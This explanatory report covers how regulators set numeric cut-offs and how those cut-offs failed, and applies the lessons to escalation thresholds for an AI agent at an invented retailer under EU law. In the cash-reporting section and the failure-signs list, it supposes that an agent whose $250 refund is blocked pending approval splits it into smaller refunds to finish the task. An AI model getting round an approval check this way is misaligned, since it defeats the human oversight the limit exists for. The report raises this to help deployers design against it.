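The retailer could calculate a limit for refunds in a similar way. Suppose it will accept losing at most $1,500 a day to wrongly paid refunds, and an audit indicates that no more than 0.5 percent of refunds are wrong. If it pays 3,000 refunds a day, it can accept an expected loss of 50 cents per refund. Dividing 50 cents by 0.5 percent gives a limit of $100. This assumes that every refund is $100, but the average is $40, so the expected loss would be about $600 a day. The difference leaves a margin in case the audit missed some errors.

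Unlike a chemical's toxicity, the risk from small refunds can rise because a threshold has been set, since a fraudster who learns of a $100 limit will ask for $99. The retailer would have to keep measuring the error rate just below the limit, and it shouldn't apply the limit to a new kind of refund that the audit never covered.

### Two lines with a band between them

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work, both to workers and to the public. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it extended to other hazards a framework that it had first published for nuclear power stations. The framework has two boundaries and three regions, and for a risk of death it gives these yearly figures:

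| Region | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

HSE's cut-off of one in a million is a yearly risk, while the FDA's is a lifetime risk. Someone exposed to a risk at HSE's cut-off for 70 years would face a total risk of about 70 in a million.

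HSE chose the lower boundary by comparing it with the ordinary risk of dying. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in any year is about one in 100, so an extra one in a million hardly changes it. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE set the upper boundary for workers at one in 1,000 because high-risk groups already faced about that risk. Most industries are far safer, so the upper boundary seldom decides a case. In construction, for example, about one worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999–2000.

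Most regulation happens in the middle region, where risks are tolerable. An employer may run such a risk only if it has assessed the risk properly, reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, and keeps reviewing it. It can refuse a further precaution only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a new identity check would cost the retailer $3,000 a month and prevent $2,000 in losses to customers. The check would fail a simple comparison of costs and benefits, but the retailer might still have to add it under the HSE test. The word "grossly" provides a margin of safety, and the employer has to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Even in the broadly acceptable region, an employer has to take reasonably practicable precautions.

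HSE describes its figures as guidelines and sometimes overrides them. The yearly risk of death from domestic gas, averaged over the population, was about one in 1.5 million, low enough to be broadly acceptable. HSE still responded with enforcement and publicity, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting tenants, often young people, at much greater risk. It has a separate limit for disasters, under which an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. That figure came from a cluster of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

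HSE's advice on new housing near chemical plants is the closest of these to an escalation threshold. HSE advises against most significant developments if a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million, and raises no safety objection if it would be below 1 in a million. Between the two, HSE looks more closely at the number of people, their vulnerability and how long they would be exposed. The limits are stricter than for existing housing because refusing permission for a new building costs much less than making an existing site safer.

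A retailer could use the same structure for address changes. The agent would make changes with a very low fraud score, refuse those with a very high one, and send the rest to staff. The retailer could also set stricter limits for a new permission than for one that customers already rely on, since withholding a permission is easier than withdrawing it. But it should choose its own figures, because HSE wrote the document to explain its own decisions and warned that companies work in a different context. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry still uses the document widely.

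### A percentage that other facts can override

US companies have to correct their accounts if an error is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Many companies and auditors had come to treat errors of less than 5 percent as immaterial unless there was outrageous conduct, such as executives stealing from the company. In August 1999, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99), which allows the 5 percent threshold as a first step but not as the whole test.

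SAB 99 describes a company whose errors overstate both its net income and its earnings per share by 4 percent, or 2 cents a share. The company can't dismiss the errors just because the percentage is small. Suppose it earned 50 cents a share and reported 52, when analysts had forecast 51. The error would hide the fact that the company missed the forecast. The bulletin lists other facts that can make a small error material. The error might hide a change in a trend, turn a loss into a profit, keep the company within the terms of a loan, raise managers' pay or conceal an illegal transaction. An error in something the company can measure exactly is also more likely to be material than one in an estimate.

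Companies have to consider errors both individually and together, and can't use one error to cancel out another that is material by itself. Regulators are less tolerant of deliberate errors. Managers who enter a small false figure to smooth earnings may break the law on accurate record-keeping even if no investor would care about the amount.

SAB 99 protects against wrongly dismissing an error by requiring a look at the circumstances before calling it immaterial, and it adds no numerical safety margin. Management judges this first and the auditor checks that judgment, but if the SEC sues for fraud, it has to prove that the error was material. The bulletin is SEC staff guidance and doesn't have the force of a Commission rule.

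For the retailer, an override would catch cases that the $100 limit misses. The agent could escalate a $15 refund if the money goes to an employee, if the payment card differs from the one used for the purchase, or if staff have already refused the same request. A program can check these facts, unlike whether a refund is "significant". Overrides also add reviews, so the retailer would need to count how many cases each one sends to staff and how many of those turn out to be wrong.

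### A running total with a register

European Union law generally requires a government to notify the European Commission before it subsidizes a company, and to wait for approval. The Commission exempts subsidies it considers too small to affect trade or competition between member states. Under Regulation 2023/2831, which took effect in January 2024, a company can receive up to €300,000 from one member state over any three years without this approval process. The Commission raised the ceiling from €200,000, largely to account for inflation.

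The limit applies to the total, whatever the size of each payment. Grants from a city, a region and a national ministry all use up the same allowance, and companies under common control share one allowance, so a business cannot collect several through subsidiaries. For a cheap loan or a guarantee, the authority counts the value of the advantage to the company, and can use the exemption only if it can calculate that value in advance.

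Suppose a company has received €280,000 over the past three years and applies for another €30,000, which would bring the total to €310,000. The whole €30,000 then falls outside the exemption, not just the €10,000 above the ceiling. The authority could offer €20,000 instead, or wait until an older grant drops out of the three-year window.

The authority has to check the total before it pays. Many authorities used to rely on companies to declare what they had already received. Since January 2026, member states have had to record these subsidies in a central national or EU register within 20 working days of granting them. Because of that delay, two authorities could each approve a grant before the other's entry appears. A register that starts empty also takes three years to build a full history.

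An agent's operator can close the first gap more easily than a government can. The retailer's system could count each refund toward the customer's total before paying it, so that two copies of the agent can't both spend the same allowance. The retailer would still have to decide which accounts belong to the same person, just as a government has to work out which companies are under common control.

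### Raising a threshold that produces too many reports

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets two thresholds for reporting a breach of personal data, such as a stolen customer list. Since 2018, organizations have had to notify their data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. They have to tell the affected people only if the risk is high. They must also record every breach, including those they don't report.

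The first threshold encourages organizations to report when in doubt, because they must be able to show that a risk is unlikely, have three days to decide, and can be fined for not reporting. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection authority, said its breach-reporting line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller concluded after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. Some organizations were over-reporting to protect themselves, and others believed they had to report everything.

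In November 2025, the European Commission proposed raising the first threshold to match the second, in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Organizations would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. They would report through a single EU portal, using a common template, and would get a shared list of circumstances that usually mean a high risk. The EU's data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion in February 2026. The 2018 threshold and the 72-hour deadline continue to apply until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both adopt the change.

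A higher threshold would also shift the burden of proof. The current rule favors reporting when the risk is uncertain, but the proposed one would allow an organization not to report a breach if it wasn't sure the risk was high. Authorities would see fewer of the moderate breaches that can reveal a common weakness, such as a flaw in widely used software. Records of unreported breaches would become more important, because authorities could inspect them to check whether organizations were underrating the risk.

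If the retailer's staff approve almost every address change they see, the retailer may want to raise its threshold too. A high approval rate isn't enough evidence by itself, since staff may be approving requests without reading them. The retailer can first apply the new threshold to past cases and count how many fraudulent changes would have gone through.

### The six methods compared

| Method | What the regulator measures | Who has to show what | Safety margin | What a deployer could copy |
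|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, animal drugs | Lifetime cancer risk of one in a million | Company supplies studies and a sensitive enough test | Cautious estimate of risk at low doses | Set a target for harm, and check that monitoring can detect a failure to meet it |
| FDA, food packaging | 0.5 parts per billion of the diet | Company shows low exposure, and the FDA decides | Worst-case assumptions about exposure | Derive a limit from past errors, and exclude known dangers |
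| HSE | Yearly risk of death, in three regions | Employer justifies not reducing a risk further | Precautions required unless grossly disproportionate | Use rules at both ends and judgment in between |
| SAB 99 | Size of an error, with 5% as a first step | Management judges, the auditor checks, and the SEC proves fraud in court | Circumstances that override the percentage | Add checkable facts that trigger escalation at any amount |
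| EU small subsidies | €300,000 per company over three years | Authority checks the total before paying | A grant that crosses the ceiling loses the whole exemption | Keep a shared total for linked accounts |
| GDPR breaches | Risk to people, with a proposed move to high risk only | Organization shows that a risk is unlikely | Reporting when in doubt, and a record of every breach | Log everything, and test a higher threshold on past cases |

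## How regulatory cut-offs have failed

A cut-off can be well reasoned and still fail in practice. The fault may lie in the number, in what the rule counts and over what period, or in who applies the rule and who checks them. A better number won't help if the rule counts the wrong thing or the wrong people apply it.

### A billion small parcels

Since 1938, US law has let the government waive import duty on low-value goods to avoid "expense and inconvenience to the Government disproportionate to the amount of revenue". Congress raised the ceiling from $200 to $800 in 2016. BDO's *CBP Suspends De Minimis Exemption and Introduces New Postal Entry Requirements* explains that the limit applied to what one person imported in one day, and that importers were not allowed to split a shipment to get under it.

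But the rule did not limit how many parcels a seller could send. Foreign online stores such as Shein and Temu posted orders directly to American customers without paying duty, while competitors that imported the same goods by the container had to pay it. The exemption became more valuable when the United States began imposing new tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), exempt shipments rose from 134 million in 2015 to over 1.36 billion in 2024. The 2024 shipments were worth $64.6 billion, according to Supply Chain Dive.

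Those figures give an average of about $48 a parcel. At most about a quarter of the parcels can have been worth more than $200, or those parcels alone would have exceeded the total. Returning to the old $200 ceiling would therefore have left at least three-quarters of them exempt. The rule's main fault was that it applied to each buyer's purchases for the day, while the growth came from sellers who had built a business on the exemption.

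The exemption saved the work of collecting a few dollars on each cheap parcel, and it lowered prices for shoppers. *The Value of De Minimis Imports* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2024) estimated that abolishing it would cost the country $10.9 billion to $13 billion a year and hurt poorer households disproportionately. The White House, however, argued that exempt parcels got less scrutiny than other imports and could carry dangerous or illegal goods.

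In December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced that it had collected more than $1 billion on 246 million parcels that would once have been exempt, or about $4 each. At that rate, exempting 2024's 1.36 billion parcels would have cost about $5.5 billion. The actual loss that year was probably smaller, since tariffs rose in 2025, but it was no longer obvious that collecting the duty was more trouble than it was worth.

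President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for all other countries on August 29. Total postal shipments to the United States were down 81 percent that day, Baertlein (2025) reported in *CBP has processed nearly 24 million parcels that would have been duty-free*. Shoppers and small businesses faced severe disruption. When a regulator lets an exemption grow for years, people come to depend on it.

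The suspension is still in force. In June 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) wrote it into its regulations with *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026) and a matching rule for mail. On August 13, a trade court rejected a challenge to it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026). Congress has also abolished the exemption from July 1, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US Trade Developments*, so the exemption will end then even if a later court overturns the suspension.

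### A $10,000 line that everyone can see

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, which chose that figure in 1972 under the Bank Secrecy Act. A teller can apply a fixed amount without judging the customer, and the reports give investigators a record of large cash movements that would otherwise leave little trace.

A reporting cut-off also shows people how to avoid a report. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf arrived at a casino in Reno with $100,000 in cash to pay part of a gambling debt. The casino told him it would have to report the cash but could accept a cashier's check, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report cash transactions over $10,000, so Ratzlaf bought checks from several of them, each for less than that amount.

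This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, even if the money was honestly earned. Banks must also add up a customer's cash deposits, and separately their withdrawals, for each day if they know about them, but Ratzlaf avoided that rule by using several banks, so none of them saw the total. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

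The ban on structuring then caught people who had nothing to hide. Terry Dehko, a grocer in Michigan, took cash to the bank before it reached $10,000 because his insurance covered no more than that. In 2013, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized more than $35,000 from his store's account. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of such seizures in 2017 and found that the money came from a legal source in about nine out of ten cases where auditors could trace it. The IRS had already narrowed its policy in 2014, and in 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money that came from a crime or that someone had structured to hide a crime.

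Another problem was that nobody adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. The Government Accountability Office (2024), in *Currency Transaction Reports*, calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. An indexed threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent. Investigators looked at only about 5 percent of the reports banks filed between 2014 and 2023.

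Defenders of the low figure can reply that nobody knows in advance which 5 percent will matter. A low figure also makes it harder to split a large sum into smaller deposits. Someone with $1 million would need at least 100 deposits to stay within a $10,000 limit, but only 14 to stay within $72,880. The STREAMLINE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed a compromise of $30,000.

Indexing would reduce unnecessary reports, but people could still split transactions because the threshold applies to each one separately. A deployer can address this by counting linked actions together, for example under a cumulative cap. An agent could also split an action without intending to evade review. If the retailer's payment tool rejects a $250 refund and requires approval, the agent might try three smaller refunds to finish the task.

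### A hazard rating that did not change with the design

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) system, the manufacturer estimates what would happen if a function failed. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be:

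| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Smaller safety margins, more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

A single fault must never be able to cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. The rating works like an approval tier because it determines how much protection and scrutiny a function gets.

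Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", reasoning that pilots would recognize the stabilizer's movement and respond as they had been trained to respond to any runaway stabilizer. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but it had not simulated a faulty sensor that would set off MCAS and several misleading cockpit warnings at the same time.

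MCAS was originally meant for unusual high-speed maneuvers. It activated only when the plane had both a steep angle to the airflow and a high g-force, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. The rating remained "major", even though a single faulty angle sensor could now activate MCAS repeatedly.

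The FAA later said the change had not triggered a new safety assessment because it did not affect high-speed cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight. According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents that described the increase. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not.

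On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed and killed all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Regulators grounded the fleet, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once for each event and never overpower the pilots. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and told the FAA to check assumptions about how pilots would react before leaving decisions about those systems to a manufacturer.

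The rating had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same malfunction on the same plane and landed safely after cutting power to the stabilizer motor, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. There is also a practical reason to rely on the manufacturer. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

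But Boeing had a strong interest in keeping MCAS classified as minor. A House committee reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing had classified its own product, and nobody independent reopened the classification when MCAS became more powerful. This, rather than the frequencies in the table, caused the failure.

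Software agents change much more often than aircraft. The retailer might reasonably rate record lookups as harmless, but if a later update lets the same tool edit records, that rating will be out of date.

### Order limits that rose with the orders

US drug distributors must report suspicious orders of controlled drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, including orders of unusual size or frequency. The regulation sets no numerical limit, so distributors set their own. In 2008, McKesson, one of the largest, paid $13.25 million to settle claims that it had failed to report such orders. It also adopted a monitoring program with a monthly limit for each pharmacy on each type of controlled drug. If an order went over the limit, McKesson was supposed to stop it and investigate.

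It made sense to let the company set and adjust these limits. A pharmacy next to a cancer clinic needs more opioids than one in a small town, and a pharmacy that starts supplying a nursing home will need more. A single national limit could have left patients in pain while barely restricting a small pharmacy that was selling to addicts.

But McKesson earned money on every order it shipped, and it could raise the limits itself. Investigators found that it had raised them without properly checking why pharmacies wanted more. In a 2019 lawsuit, New York's attorney general alleged that distributors had warned pharmacies nearing their limits and helped them get around those limits. Fast-growing orders, which should have drawn more attention to a pharmacy, could instead become the reason for raising its limit.

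McKesson processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between June 2008 and May 2013 and reported 16 as suspicious, or about one in 100,000, according to the Justice Department. All 16 concerned a single customer that McKesson had recently dropped. Under a new settlement announced in January 2017, the company paid $150 million, accepted an independent monitor and agreed to stop shipping controlled drugs from distribution centers in four states for several years.

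Distributors have argued that they were filling prescriptions written by licensed doctors, and that the DEA received data on every opioid shipment. In 2022 a federal judge in West Virginia accepted much of this argument and ruled for McKesson and two other distributors, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2025. The argument explains part of the growth in sales, but not why a company with a monitoring program reported almost nothing.

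The fault was in how the limits were administered, since no starting number could have worked for long if the people it restrained could keep raising it. A national settlement in 2022 addressed this by barring the three distributors' sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders. It also set up an independent clearinghouse to combine the distributors' data, because a pharmacy can stay under each company's limit by splitting its orders among them.

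The retailer could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its customer-service manager is judged on waiting times and raises the refund limit from $100 to $150 when the queue gets long, then to $250 a few months later. Each increase solves an immediate problem, but if nobody outside the team checks the error rate first, the limit will depend on workload instead of risk.

### A radiation risk that nobody had agreed to

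In July 1990, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear materials, announced a policy called "below regulatory concern". It set out when the agency would release slightly radioactive material from its control. The material could be waste, recycled equipment, consumer products or the land and buildings of a closed plant.

Under the NRC's 1990 policy statement, the average dose from each exempted practice to the most exposed group had to be below 10 millirem a year, or 1 millirem if the practice spread material widely, as consumer products do. The total dose to everyone exposed had to be below 1,000 person-rem a year. Person-rem is the number of people exposed multiplied by their average dose in rem, and a rem is 1,000 millirem.

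The NRC did not claim that these doses were safe. It used the linear model, under which no dose is free of risk, and assumed that each rem carries a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. The limits then work out as follows:

- 10 millirem a year = 0.01 rem × 0.0005 = 5 in a million a year
- 5 in a million × 70 years = 350 in a million over a lifetime
- 1,000 person-rem × 0.0005 = 0.5 expected deaths a year from each practice

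The lifetime risk at the 10-millirem limit was 350 times the FDA's one-in-a-million level. Like Williams in the cosmetic dyes case, the NRC pointed to natural radiation. Living in Denver instead of Washington adds 60 to 70 millirem a year, and a return flight across the country adds about 5, yet hardly anyone considers this when deciding where to live or whether to fly. The agency wanted to concentrate on larger risks and to replace case-by-case exemptions with a consistent standard.

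NRC commissioner James Curtiss supported the policy but thought the collective limit should be 100 person-rem instead of 1,000. In views the NRC sent to Congress in September 1990, he calculated that about 15 exempted practices, each near the 1,000 limit, would cause 5 to 10 extra cases of serious illness a year. Chairman Kenneth Carr replied that estimates based on tiny doses to huge numbers of people were very uncertain. He also pointed out that the NRC had long exempted smoke detectors, which gave the public a collective dose of about 800 person-rem a year.

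To keep the calculation simple, the agency also left individual doses below 0.1 millirem a year out of the collective total, which created Lundgren and Stefánsson's problem of the 230,000 towns in a real policy. If a practice had given 0.09 millirem a year to each of the roughly 250 million people then in the country, the collective dose would have been 22,500 person-rem a year, or about 11 expected deaths by the NRC's own assumption. The policy would have counted that dose as zero.

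The public was reacting to more than the numbers. Unlike people who move to Denver, a family near a landfill with exempted waste might not have chosen the risk or benefited from it. The NRC declined to consider whether a practice was useful enough to justify its risk, and left that judgment to "affected elements of society". But it also intended to stop states from applying stricter rules to the waste, arguing that different standards would cause confusion. Curtiss thought this incongruous, because he saw no reason for the NRC to dictate how a state handled the waste if the risk was too small to concern the agency.

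Geer (1991), in *Below Regulatory Concern*, reports that five states passed laws banning such waste from ordinary landfills. Public Citizen, 28 other groups and the state of Maine sued, arguing that the public had no chance to comment on the draft. The NRC had taken comments on an earlier proposal, but doing so had not produced agreement.

According to its 1993 withdrawal notice, the NRC began a consensus-building process in February 1991, after issuing the policy, and suspended the whole policy in July. It ended the process in December because it could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew it in August 1993.

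Congress left the NRC's power to grant individual exemptions in place, so only the attempt to set a single general threshold failed. The number was open to criticism, but a stricter one might also have failed, because it would still have overridden the states and given people near a landfill no say. The policy failed mainly because of how the NRC had adopted and administered it.

### Has recent nuclear reform revived the idea?

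In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its approach to low radiation doses. Some experts saw a chance to bring back a "below regulatory concern" threshold, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026 doesn't restore one, and it keeps the linear model and the basic dose limits for workers and the public.

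However, it would abolish the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are below the limits. The NRC would replace that duty with a series of thresholds that require stronger precautions as doses rise. Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026). In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the agency of giving in to political pressure.

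The proposal also includes a 25-millirem threshold for reporting radioactive releases from a plant. At a public meeting in August, one participant said this looked like the basis for a "below regulatory concern" level. David Garmon of the NRC staff "categorically" denied it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). He said plants would still have to measure and record their releases down to zero, even when they did not have to report them.

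Garmon's distinction is real. Under the 1990 policy, material could leave the NRC's control altogether, while a plant below the new reporting threshold would keep its license, dose limits and records. But the proposal revives part of the older idea, because below certain doses nobody would have to ask whether a cheap precaution could reduce them further. HSE's framework keeps that duty even for broadly acceptable risks.

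The dispute over consent has also returned. More than 550 people joined the August meeting, and staff ran out of time to answer their questions. The NRC turned down requests for a longer comment period because it had to meet the executive order's deadline. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) support changing the standard for new reactors but report other experts' concern that even a scientifically justified change could damage public confidence. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists December 31, 2026, as the date for the final rule.

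### Five types of failure and their early signs

- Volume: each case stays small, but there are far more of them than when someone set the line. The count and total value below the line grow much faster than the activity as a whole.
- Splitting: people, or the agent itself, break a large action into small ones. Cases bunch up just under the limit, or several small actions share a customer, an account or a purpose.
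- Classification by an interested party: whoever benefits from a low rating assigns it. The rating stays the same after the system gains new powers, or it depends on an untested assumption that someone will step in.
- Limits raised by those they bind: the team under the limit can change it. Increases follow soon after cases reach the limit, decreases are rare, and almost nothing gets reported.
- Lack of consent: the people who bear the risk had no part in accepting it. They object to having the line at all, and a stricter number does not satisfy them.

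## Decisions the law does not let a deployer leave to an agent

A deployer can set an escalation threshold only for decisions that the law lets it automate. For some decisions about people, the law requires a person to take part, or entitles the affected person to a human review afterwards, however small the expected loss. The laws that apply to the invented retailer depend on where its customers live, so suppose it sells to people in the European Union and California.

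### Decisions by software alone under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 give the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples. Other effects count if they seriously alter a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 does not set a minimum amount of money that must be at stake.

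Dutch courts have applied Article 22 to ride-hailing drivers. In 2021, an Amsterdam court held that the article covered Ola's automated deductions from drivers' earnings for rides its software classified as invalid. In 2023, an appeals court reached the same conclusion about Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud, because Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

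Article 22 of the GDPR allows automation if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A deployer can therefore either escalate the decision so that a person is meaningfully involved before it takes effect, or use an exception and provide human intervention on request. Using an exception requires far fewer reviews, but the contract exception is narrow, because the guidelines don't treat automation as necessary if a less intrusive method would work.

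### When a score settles the decision

A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having software produce a score and leaving the final step to someone else. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, considered a case in which a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as trade secrets. It said its business partners made the actual decisions.

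The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling relied on the German court's account that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it either. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The court then sent the case back to Germany to settle whether national law authorized the scoring.

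Suppose the retailer's agent recommends closing every account with a fraud score above 90, and staff confirm 99 percent of the recommendations. A person formally makes each decision, but the score may in effect determine nearly all of them. The high agreement rate could also mean that the score is accurate. To show that its staff make the decisions, the retailer would need records of what they reviewed and why they rejected some recommendations.

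The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may automate such decisions. It would also let companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, describes this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise draft from the Council appears to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new text.

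### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products covered by Annex I, or if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. These include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits.

A person who takes a real part in a decision can bring it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider (the system's developer or supplier) can't make a system low-risk under the AI Act simply by requiring human involvement. The provider has to classify the system before anyone chooses an escalation threshold.

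Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does one of four limited jobs, which the guidelines illustrate:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level
- improving finished human work, such as flagging contradictions in it
- detecting unusual patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's grading
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim

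The Act presumes that such a system poses no significant risk because it doesn't materially influence the decision. This resembles a de minimis rule, but it depends on the system's role rather than on how much harm a mistake would do. Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't claim the exemption by making its own argument that the risk is small.

Many agents that ask for approval would fail this test. An agent that recommends refusing a benefit and waits for an official to confirm does more than preparatory work, because it has evaluated the case. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting their reliability or behavior, can never use the exemption. The European Commission would also judge linked agents as one system, so a company couldn't qualify for the exemption by having one agent handle the documents, another the scoring and a third the recommendation.

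The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, much as Boeing rated its own software. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendments weakened the register slightly by no longer requiring providers to summarize their reasons in it.

The European Commission would treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A deployer that puts an agent that wasn't classed as high-risk to a high-risk use can take on the provider's legal duties.

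### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to trust software too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

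Neither article requires a person to approve every action or sets a share of decisions to review. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people usually have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the provider and deployer can choose an escalation threshold if they can show the resulting oversight is effective.

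These duties are not yet in force. The AI half of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, delayed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and to Annex I products from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The regulation left Articles 6(3) and 14 unchanged in substance.

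Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Agents change often, so they may not stay exempt for long. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

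### Does Article 14 put the blame on the overseer?

Critics of human-oversight rules worry that one employee will have to answer for a system that nobody could have supervised. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the company that built the system, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that oversight rules can make matters worse, because people often fail to catch errors, yet their presence gives agencies and vendors an excuse for using flawed software.

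The death of Elaine Herzberg shows why it can be hard to assign blame. An Uber test car driving itself struck and killed her in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and that a driver watching the road would probably have had time to react. They also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to address drivers' tendency to lose attention when a machine does most of the driving.

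Defenders of Article 14 of the EU AI Act can point out that it places the duty on the provider, and that Article 26 places duties on the deployer. The Act's fines fall on the provider and deployer, not on the employee who oversees the system. If an overseer had no time to read a case or no power to stop it, that is evidence against the employer.

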